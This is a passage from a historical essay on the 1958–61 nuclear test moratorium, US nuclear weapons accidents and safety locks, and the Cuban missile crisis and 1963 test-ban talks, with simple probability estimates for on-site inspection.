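The agreement on detection began to break down within months. The experts had relied heavily on one American underground test, Rainier, conducted in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists at Geneva, considered the new data much more reliable, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The new data suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes.

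When American officials announced this in January 1959, the Soviet delegation treated it as a diversion and refused to reopen the technical questions. A week later Dulles warned at a White House meeting that Moscow would see the American change of position as a breach of faith. The Soviet scientists were right to challenge the earthquake numbers, because the air force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that the mistake did not become known for several years.

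A second objection came from Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND. He argued that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a very large underground cavity. The gas would press more gently on the distant walls, and less of the energy would pass into the rock as a shock wave. This is called decoupling. In theory it could weaken the signal by a factor of 200:

100 kilotons ÷ 200 = 0.5 kilotons

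An explosion of that size would be indistinguishable from the small earthquakes. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, told Eisenhower in July 1959 that inspectors would have to check about 1,715 shocks a year in the Soviet Union to have a reasonable chance of catching a series of small tests. That figure was based on the mistaken earthquake count.

Decoupling worked in theory but would be difficult to carry out. A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher estimated that hiding a 10-kiloton test would take a hole of a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere about 124 metres across. A country testing this way would also have to hide the excavated rock. John McCloy, one of Dulles's former disarmament advisers, thought the difficulties "almost insurmountable", but Harold Brown, a physicist on the American delegation, came to think decoupling was easier than people had supposed.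 He noted that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in public.

The negotiators' answer was to make cheating risky, since they could not make it impossible. In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting 20 percent of the unidentified shocks above a certain size, or about 20 a year. If inspectors chose events at random, the chance that they would visit the site of at least one of *n* secret tests would be:

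1 − 0.8^*n*

The chance that inspectors would visit the site of at least one secret test is 20 percent for one test, 67 percent for five, and 89 percent for ten. A visit might still find nothing, and a well-muffled test might never reach the list of suspicious events. But a government that needed a series of tests to develop a weapon would have run a serious risk of being caught. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

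The two sides came closest to an agreement in the spring of 1960, when they settled on the outline of a treaty. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which a separate moratorium would have halted. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to decide the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium in Paris in May, but the meeting collapsed because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory.

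### Who stopped, and on what terms

The halt had begun before these questions were settled. On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. He told Lewis Strauss, who opposed the decision, that the alternative offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. The United States fired 13 shots in the last seven days, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, and the Soviet Union continued testing until 3 November.

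The moratorium's terms were loose from the start and loosened further at the end of December 1959, when Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test as long as the Western powers did not. France had made no such promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960, which gave Moscow a possible excuse to resume testing.

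The moratorium covered only test explosions, so both countries could go on designing weapons, flight-testing missiles and building warheads. The table compares the test counts that the two governments later published with stockpile figures from the series used earlier.

| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 7,345 | 869 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 12,298 | 1,060 |
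| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 22,229 | 2,471 |

The American and Soviet stockpiles both roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. American factories were mostly building designs tested before the moratorium, so the halt in testing did little to slow production. Slowing the growth in numbers would have required a limit on production, because a longer halt in testing would have held back only new types of weapon.

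### Experiments too small to count

The United States also carried out secret experiments that released a little nuclear energy, prompted by a safety problem with newer bombs. In older bombs, crews could keep the nuclear material apart from the conventional explosive until shortly before use. This was difficult with the smaller boosted designs of the late 1950s, so designers wanted them to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at any one point would not cause a nuclear explosion.

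In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might fail this requirement. Four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958 were in doubt. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the laboratory investigated without a full test. Its scientists put a very small amount of uranium or plutonium in a weapon's explosive assembly, buried it 50 to 100 feet down and fired it. They repeated this with slightly more material each time until they detected the start of a chain reaction. From this they could estimate how the complete weapon would behave.

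Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more energy than a pound of high explosive, and the government decided that they were not weapon tests. Los Alamos carried out 35 of them, starting in January 1960, and the largest released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound. On 7 August 1961 Kennedy approved raising the limit for laboratory experiments to one ton, according to the State Department's document list *August 1961*.

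The original experiments do not seem a serious breach of the moratorium, because their yields were tiny and they could contribute almost nothing to the design of new boosted weapons. But the American government alone decided what counted as a test, and it told nobody outside the government. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have detected such experiments in the other country.

The pause also made it harder to fix weapons with safety problems. Los Alamos could switch one weapon to a safer version because it had already tested that version at full yield. It could specify a safer design for another weapon, but could not prove that the design would work until testing resumed.

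### Why Khrushchev resumed

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that the Soviet Union would soon test again. Sakharov passed him a note during the meeting, warning that new tests would help the United States improve its weapons and damage the disarmament talks. Over dinner Khrushchev rebuked him for half an hour or more, saying that the Soviet Union had to test at least as much as the United States and conduct policy from a position of strength.

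Khrushchev gave Nehru a fuller defence in Moscow on 6 September, five days after the first explosion. According to the Soviet *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (Vinogradov, 1961), Nehru called the decision a blow to world opinion and said it would make Kennedy's position even more difficult. Khrushchev answered that the West had met his proposal for a German peace treaty with threats of war. The dispute was over West Berlin, which the Western powers occupied and Khrushchev wanted them to leave. He added that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer than a third as many tests as the Western powers, and that the West had not condemned France.

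Khrushchev was justifying himself to a critic, so his account should be read with some caution, but the Berlin crisis is a convincing motive. He was trying to force a settlement when he had only four ICBM launchers, and very large bombs were a way to look stronger than he was. Burr and Montford add that the Soviet military had been pressing him to end the moratorium.

*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) records that American observers counted 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The later Soviet count is higher. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. It was designed to yield more than 100 megatons, but Sakharov had halved the yield to reduce the fallout. By his 1958 estimate, the bomb could still kill up to half a million people over 5,000 years.

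Protest groups that usually criticised the United States now criticised Moscow. Time reported that Russell's followers planned a sit-down protest near the Soviet embassy in London, and that a Nigerian union leader asked what had happened to the sympathy the Soviets had shown over the French tests in the Sahara.

The United States had also been moving toward resuming tests. That summer a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no urgent need for tests and expected the country to keep some technological superiority for a while without them. The Joint Chiefs strongly disagreed. In early August Kennedy told the National Security Council that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about opinion at the United Nations. He had ordered preparations for tests to be held no earlier than 1962. The moratorium would probably not have lasted much longer even if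 Khrushchev had waited.

### What the laboratories learned, and what the pause was worth

The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. Atmospheric tests did not resume until the spring of 1962. The government had dismantled much of its test organisation, and many experienced people had moved to other work. William Ogle, who helped direct the American tests, spent years writing a history of this episode so that the country would be better prepared next time. In a foreword, the weapons scientist John Foster called the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

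The many problems Ogle describes in the 1962 Pacific tests are weak evidence that the test moratorium had ruined American skill with bombs, because they were mostly missile failures in ambitious high-altitude experiments. One missile carrying a test warhead blew up about a minute after launch and dropped debris on Johnston Island. Another burned on its launch pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium. A test called Bluegill succeeded only on the fourth attempt.

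The laboratories' more serious complaint was about the reliability of the weapons. Robert Thorn of Los Alamos told a congressional panel in 1985 that his laboratory had certified some weapons without full tests during the moratorium because it trusted its calculations too much. When the laboratory later tested them, some worked and others did not. Ogle's colleagues, who completed his book, conclude that without testing, a large part of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s.

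This testimony comes from people who knew the weapons well, but the sources are less than fully independent. Thorn and Donald Westervelt wrote the Los Alamos report on the safety experiments, and Westervelt was one of the editors who finished Ogle's book, which quotes Thorn at length. All of the testimony dates from the mid-1980s, when the Soviet Union was proposing another moratorium and the laboratories opposed a complete ban. The failures also partly reflect a choice to certify untested designs. A laboratory that expected a long pause could have relied more on designs it had already proved. Los Alamos Science (1983) also notes that American scientists made substantial progress in mathematical modelling during the moratorium.

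There is also little sign that the United States lost its lead because of the pause. Both sides stopped testing, so neither gained three years on the other. The Soviet Union gained its advantage at the end of the pause, because it had prepared in secret and could test in the atmosphere about eight months before the United States. That supports the laboratories' advice to stay ready to test, but it does not show that stopping was a mistake.

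The moratorium's benefits were also smaller than its three-year length suggests. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958, or about 38 a year. They put the total for the two superpowers in 1961 and 1962 at more than 200, though this figure includes underground tests. Averaged over 1959 to 1962, that is at least 50 a year. The moratorium may therefore have only postponed much of the testing it seemed to prevent.

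The moratorium contributed more to the agreement that followed. The Geneva talks had shown that underground tests were the hard ones to monitor, and that countries could watch for atmospheric tests with far less intrusion. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it because he wanted a complete one. The 1963 treaty was similarly limited and left underground tests legal.

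Because of their experience in 1961, the Joint Chiefs supported that treaty on the condition that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it. The air force kept aircraft for the purpose and held exercises with the laboratories. But resuming tests came to seem less likely, and money became harder to find. In 1975 the air force withdrew its support, and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the commitment.

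## Weapons accidents and false alarms, 1958–1968

American forces accidentally dropped, burned and lost nuclear weapons, and their missile warning system once falsely reported an attack after detecting the moon. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints a Defense Department list of 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, though in several the bomb's conventional explosive went off. The United States could reduce this danger without Soviet agreement, so the accidents show how a government handled a nuclear risk it could act on alone.

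### Mars Bluff and the locking pin

On 11 March 1958 a B-47 bomber carrying a 30-kiloton fission bomb left Georgia for an exercise in England. A steel pin locked the bomb in place, but air force rules required the crew to withdraw it for take-off and landing so that they could drop the bomb quickly in an emergency. According to American Heritage's *Aircraft 53-1876A Has Lost a Device*, the loading team had trouble with the pin that morning and hammered it in. Nobody then tested the pin with the bomb's weight on the rack. The crew would lose points in the exercise if the checks ran past 10:30.

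The crew could not reinsert the bomb's locking pin in flight. The bombardier climbed into the bomb bay to find it, pulled himself up for a better look, and apparently grabbed the emergency release. The bomb broke through the closed doors and exploded behind a house at Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The explosion left a crater 50 feet across and injured six people.

Only the conventional explosive went off. Bombs of that generation had a removable capsule of nuclear material. According to American Heritage, the capsule was elsewhere in the aircraft, but according to the Defense Department's summary, quoted in *March 11, 1958*, there was no capsule on board. A nuclear explosion was impossible on either account.

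Within days the air force ordered crews to keep the pin in at all times. It could have done so ten months earlier, in May 1957, when a B-36 coming in to land in New Mexico dropped a bomb while someone was removing the pin under the same rule. That bomb's explosive also detonated. American Heritage adds that designers promptly switched to an explosive that an impact could not set off. That can't have been true of the whole stockpile, because the explosives in some bombs detonated in crashes in 1966 and 1968.

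### Sealed bombs and one-point safety

By 1958 the United States was introducing "sealed-pit" weapons, with the plutonium or uranium permanently inside the explosive. They suited the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which wanted part of its bomber force armed and ready at all times. But Lewis Strauss warned that a crash could now scatter plutonium and force an evacuation. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that in August 1958 a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

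The main design standard for these weapons was one-point safety, meaning that setting off the explosive at a single point should not cause a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos investigated it secretly during the test moratorium. Most designs could meet the standard because the explosive around the core must go off at several points together to squeeze the core evenly, and a fire or a blow will usually set it off at only one. Wellerstein explains in *Accidents and the bomb* (2014) that the first implosion bombs had dozens of explosive segments, so one going off alone would only blow the core apart. Some later designs needed just two points of detonation, which complicated the question of whether they were one-point safe.

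A bomb can be one-point safe and still explode because of an electrical fault. If a fire melts the solder on a circuit board and the solder connects the battery to the firing switch, the explosive goes off at every point at the right moment, as it would over a target.

In February 1959 Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, completed a survey of the dangers of weapons accidents. Its author, apparently the physicist Carl Carlson, called safety a matter of "playing percentages", because a perfectly safe weapon would not be useful. He feared that an accidental explosion might provoke a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness" or be mistaken for the start of a war. The same month General Thomas Power, the commander of the Strategic Air Command, wrote that safety had to be balanced against reliability and quick reaction.

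### The moon over Greenland

Quick reaction also depended on warning. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System used giant radars to detect missiles coming over the Arctic at least 15 minutes before they landed. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around 1 October 1960. To save money, the air force opened it without the tracking radar that was supposed to help weed out false alarms, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*.

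On 5 October the moon rose into the radar beams and set off the highest alarm level at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. But the computers predicted no points of impact, so the staff treated the alarm as false. According to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, SAC did the same. Engineers then filtered out echoes from the moon. Over the following months they dealt with more false alarms from passing vehicles, test equipment and satellites.

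*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the more frightening popular version, in which the radar reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Ray and Wainstein, who worked from military records, give no such figure and describe no preparations to retaliate. Still, the staff had an easy clue that day in the lack of plausible impact points, and the alarm would have been much harder to dismiss without it.

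### What the switches did at Goldsboro

SAC also kept some B-52s in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board to guard against a surprise attack. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 bombs fell out. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* puts the power of each at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, or about 4 megatons.

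Sandia's engineers examined both bombs and reported in February:

- **The first bomb** came closer to exploding. As the aircraft broke up, cords pulled out the bomb's safety pins, as they would have in a deliberate drop. The bomb began its arming sequence and came down by parachute. The arm/safe switch was still at "safe", and it prevented the explosion.
- **The second bomb** fell without a working parachute, and its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts that the bomb needed to detonate.

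In 1969 Parker Jones of Sandia wrote a more alarming assessment. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that he counted three of the four safety devices as having failed and wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. McNamara had earlier said that the country escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

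The sequence of events is fairly well established, but how close the bombs came to detonating is not. The crash imitated a real bombing run, which the designers had not adequately guarded against, so the pins did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. The last switch on the first bomb worked, but switches of the same type had failed in other incidents, and the second bomb showed that a crash could turn one. Nobody has reliably estimated the chance that the first bomb's switch would have failed. Even the basic facts are easy to misread. The National Security Archive first named the wrong bomb as the closer call and corrected itself after hearing from Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had written a history of nuclear accidents.

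The engineers urged the air force to speed up a modification, already under way, that removed the cords. The flights continued.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

Another danger was that someone might use a weapon without permission. By 1960 allied forces in Europe had aircraft and missiles ready to carry American warheads. Members of Congress who toured the bases that winter concluded that the American guards had only "token custody". According to a hearing transcript published by the National Security Archive, they worried about sabotage, espionage and a "Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a physicist advising them, suggested an electronic lock under American control.

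The device became known as a permissive action link, and it keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Taylor (1962), then Kennedy's military adviser, described two early approaches in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*. Sandia had a simple combination lock that would delay a skilled intruder by two to four hours. Livermore was developing a system that would also resist tampering, but it needed several more years and would not fit existing weapons. Taylor noted that the scientists had started the work themselves and chosen their own objectives.

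Kennedy did not wait for the better lock. In The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June, he ordered permissive links for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had proposed several versions:

- Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number.
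- On bombs that could not take this lock quickly, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, a part without which the bomb would not work.
- For short-range missiles and some artillery shells, troops would store the arming plugs in self-destructing safes.

Wiesner thought these locks would stop a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, but they could not guarantee that a stolen weapon would be useless to the thief. The programme would take until August 1964, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million. The programme received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

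The armed services feared that the locks could leave troops unable to use their weapons. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the congressional committee in September 1962 that the locks were useful in some places, but he opposed rushing them onto weapons that only Americans could reach. He warned that a nuclear explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, or cut its communications, and the troops would be "disarmed in effect". The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, shared this concern. His group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

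Wiesner answered that headquarters could release the codes early, which would restore the old level of readiness. Early release would also remove the protection during a crisis, when unauthorised use was most likely. The order did not cover missiles based in the United States. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on those missiles until after a feasibility report.

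### Palomares, Thule and the end of armed flights

In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosive in at least two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium over the countryside. Another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the navy took nearly three months to recover it. Because the Spanish government wanted to avoid the nuclear question, American press officers spoke of "the thing that is not a bomb". The United States cleaned up the site, but the Strategic Air Command kept flying armed bombers for two more years.

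On 21 January 1968 a fire forced the crew of another B-52 to bail out near the Thule base. One man died, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice. The conventional explosive in all four hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered radioactive debris. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Danish ministers then declared publicly that their ban on nuclear weapons covered Greenland and its airspace, and the American and Danish governments needed four months to negotiate a new agreement.

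SAC kept a B-52 above the radar station so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The flights were meant to prevent a misunderstanding, but they carried hydrogen bombs over a place where an accidental explosion would have looked very much like the start of a war.

SAC stopped carrying nuclear weapons on airborne alert almost at once. The Defense Department later cited the accidents, the rising cost of the flights, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. SAC had continued the flights after the accidents at Goldsboro and Palomares, but the missiles probably made the decision to stop much easier in 1968 because SAC needed the flights less.

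The two crashes also led to a stricter standard. The annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was to be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. For an arsenal of exactly that size, the limit for each weapon was:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 10 billion per year

In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they could not predict when some weapons would explode in an accident, or even calculate how unsafe those weapons were. Senior officials decided that further studies and gradual replacement would be enough, since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. The engineers disagreed and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, including the B28, the type of bomb destroyed at Thule.

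That safety record is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of the 32 listed accidents had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them caused one. Many of the early accidents did not test whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear capsule was not in the bomb.

### Secrecy and the failure to learn

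The American stockpile more than quadrupled between 1958 and 1967, while the government changed pins, cords, radar filters and locks. Secrecy may be one reason the accidents did not prompt a broader reconsideration. The public did not learn how close the first Goldsboro bomb had come to detonating until decades later. Presidents also heard reassuring summaries. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum answering a request Kennedy made seven months after Goldsboro, told him that protection against accidental nuclear explosions in NATO was adequate. Wellerstein, drawing on Schlosser's research, writes that the air force eventually stopped reporting some accidents to Sandia, whose staff were best able to find the faults.

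But much of this history was public at the time. Mars Bluff made international news, but reporters lost interest within three days. The air force advertised its airborne alert flights, according to *The Perils of Chrome Dome* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. McNamara knew about Goldsboro and still presided over a growing arsenal. Secrecy helps explain slow repairs and weak public pressure, but it does not explain why informed officials kept building weapons.

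In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for the cause in the organisations themselves and tested two theories against the nuclear record. High-reliability theorists believe that well-run organisations can handle dangerous technology safely through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. Normal accident theorists think serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene. Sagan found more support for the second view. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, he argues that extra safeguards can add complexity and make operators overconfident. The bomber over Thule fits this argument especially well. He also describes organisations that cover up failures or blame the person nearest to them.

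The evidence on learning is more mixed. The organisations learned quickly about faulty parts but were much slower to question practices that their war plans depended on. Radar engineers fixed one source of false alarms after another, and the air force changed its pin rule within days of Mars Bluff. But the earlier accident in New Mexico had not led it to change that rule, and SAC kept flying armed bombers for seven years after Goldsboro.

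### Whether fewer weapons would have helped

There is a good argument against treating every accident as a case for disarmament. The danger at Goldsboro lay in the bomb's design, so better devices were arguably the right response. A smaller arsenal would still have had bombs with the same switch. Disarming the bombers might also have left them more exposed to a surprise attack.

The number of weapons still mattered somewhat. If weapons are equally risky and accidents are independent, the total risk is roughly the number of weapons multiplied by the risk of each. Over those nine years, the average American weapon would have had to become more than four times safer to keep the total risk constant. Slower production would also have left fewer weapons to repair when engineers found a fault.

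The risk of an accident probably depended more on how the military handled its weapons than on how many it owned, since a bomb in storage could not fall out of an aircraft. Sandia's 1987 history of weapon safety concluded that nobody could claim to have done everything possible for safety while the weapons stood fully assembled and ready for combat. Sagan likewise emphasizes reducing the number kept ready for immediate use. In 1968 SAC removed one source of risk by ending the armed flights, without giving up any bombs. It kept some bombers on ground alert with nuclear weapons loaded.

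## The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Within ten months they had agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. This is the best-known case of a nuclear scare followed by restraint. But the United States had offered much the same treaty before the crisis, and the largest Soviet missile build-up came after it.

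### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

In 1962 the United States had about 25,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. In the middle of that year the Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers, and its many medium-range missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. Because Washington had exposed the missile gap as false in late 1961, Soviet leaders also knew that the Americans could find and count their missiles.

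Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, think Khrushchev mainly wanted to correct this imbalance quickly and cheaply. Medium-range missiles in Cuba could partly substitute for ICBMs, and American officials thought the deployment would double the number of warheads Soviet missiles could deliver against the United States. American statements had added to Soviet fears. Early in 1962 Kennedy said that the United States might have to use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. In June McNamara described a strategy of attacking military targets and sparing cities, which looked to Moscow like preparation for a first strike.

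Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had tried to invade at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He may have wanted to counter the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and may have hoped that success in Cuba would help him in Berlin. Kahan and Long wrote without access to Soviet archives, so their ranking of his motives is an informed judgement.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that Khrushchev imposed the plan on the country's political and military leaders. According to Time's extract from his memoir, *Breaking with Moscow*, the military disliked "quick fixes" and wanted a long, expensive programme to reach rough equality with the United States. Khrushchev did not expect much trouble, and in July he assured the Cuban minister Che Guevara that there would be "no big reaction from the US side", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

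Kahan and Long argue that the Kennedy administration helped cause the crisis by pushing its lead so far. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* traces part of the danger back to the technological competition that followed Sputnik, which brought extra money to the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. The American lead gave Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba, but it did not force him to do so secretly or to deny it. Kennedy had publicly warned him not to put offensive missiles there, and the deception made it harder for Kennedy to accept them. McNamara reportedly said early in the crisis that "a missile is a missile", wherever it was based, and he doubted that the missiles in Cuba changed much militarily.

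### The secret trade and the incidents nobody ordered

Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike and an invasion, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to reconsider, but it could not stop work on missiles already in Cuba. On 27 October the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union did not. He also offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and the later withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey, provided that Moscow kept the part about Turkey secret. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles.

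Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson and the Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) recounts how Kennedy hid the truth about the settlement at the expense of Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, who had favoured a trade. In 1963 McNamara, who knew about the Turkish missiles, told Congress that American military power was "the only reason" Khrushchev had withdrawn. The secrecy made a compromise look like a Soviet surrender, which probably strengthened the belief on both sides that nuclear superiority had worked. Even the public promise about Cuba was an implicit understanding that was "never formally buttoned down", according to a later White House memorandum published by the State Department.

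Kahan and Long doubt that anyone can separate the effect of nuclear superiority from that of the much stronger American conventional forces around Cuba. Despite its size, the nuclear lead also gave Kennedy only limited safety, because the small Soviet force could still have killed tens of millions of Americans in a first strike.

Some of the most dangerous events happened without orders from either leader. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba. NTI's *Ask the Experts* (2022) points out that Khrushchev had not authorised this. The same day another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory by mistake. Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *What ever happened to our fear of Armageddon?* (2022) states that these troops would have used them against an American invasion, though nobody can be sure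 of that.

The most famous incident involved B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that each carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships tracked it on 27 October and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know about the torpedo. There are two main versions of what happened next:

- Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit, said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, threatened to fire while still under water. In the account printed by Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" He then consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.
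- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the stairway, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

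In 2022 the National Security Archive published a translation of Arkhipov's only known public account, a 1997 talk. He described the lights and the gunfire, but mentioned an emergency dive only as something the captain could have ordered. He did not say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo, and he left out his own part. Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. American ships' logs confirm the pursuit and the practice charges. There is therefore good evidence that a frightened captain had a nuclear weapon and might have believed he was under attack, but weaker evidence that he ordered his crew to prepare it.

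### From 20 inspections to a deadlock over three or seven

On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis began, the United States and Britain offered Moscow two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, because governments still could not reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. The United States had likewise refused a Soviet proposal in November 1961 to ban those three kinds of test and add an uninspected moratorium on underground tests.

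After the crisis the two leaders returned to the question of a comprehensive test ban. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that its end had made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of testing. He had refused all inspections since late 1961, but now accepted two or three a year on Soviet territory. He also offered three sites for "black boxes", sealed automatic stations that would record earth tremors.

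Khrushchev believed he was meeting an American offer. He understood that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Soviet deputy foreign minister Kuznetsov on 30 October that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. An interpreter supported Dean, but no American record of the conversation exists. Kennedy also objected that the proposed stations were outside the main earthquake zones, where they would be most useful. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations but would not raise the number of inspections.

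| Date | Yearly inspections the West wanted | Yearly inspections Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962–January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Subject dropped | None |

Talks in New York in late January failed. Kennedy had secretly authorised his representative to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet delegates would not go above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" and that Western scientists wanted inspections to send in spies. His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get observers into the Soviet Union. Soviet security had also recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, the colonel who had told the West how few ICBMs the country had.

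On 1 April the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections and seven automatic stations, according to an official history published by the LBJ Library (2025). Two weeks later, in a joint letter to Khrushchev reproduced in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Kennedy and Macmillan (1963) suggested a quota spread over several years and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. They wrote that Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and leave the procedures until later, while they wanted to know how an inspection would work before deciding how many they needed.

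The difference between three and seven was smaller than it seemed. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, points out that neither number was a technical finding. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. A rough calculation supports this. With 100 suspicious shocks a year, as in the American proposal of 1960, the chance that random inspections would reach at least one of *n* secret tests would be:

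- with three inspections, 1 − 0.97^*n*, or 14 percent for five tests and 26 percent for ten
- with seven inspections, 1 − 0.93^*n*, or 30 percent for five tests and 52 percent for ten

Seven inspections would have roughly doubled a cheater's risk of being caught, but would still have missed many violations. By 1962 American scientists had discovered that they had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, so the chance of detection would have been higher with either number of inspections. Political opposition was a greater obstacle than the limits of detection. Conservatives in Congress already thought the American terms too weak, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in April that superiority required energetic testing "in all environments". A comprehensive treaty with five inspections might well have failed in the Senate.

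### The speech, the hotline and the Moscow talks

By the end of May, opinion in the Senate was moving towards a smaller agreement. The IAEA, the United Nations nuclear agency, notes that 34 senators proposed a resolution urging a partial test ban. By then Khrushchev had agreed to receive the Western envoys.

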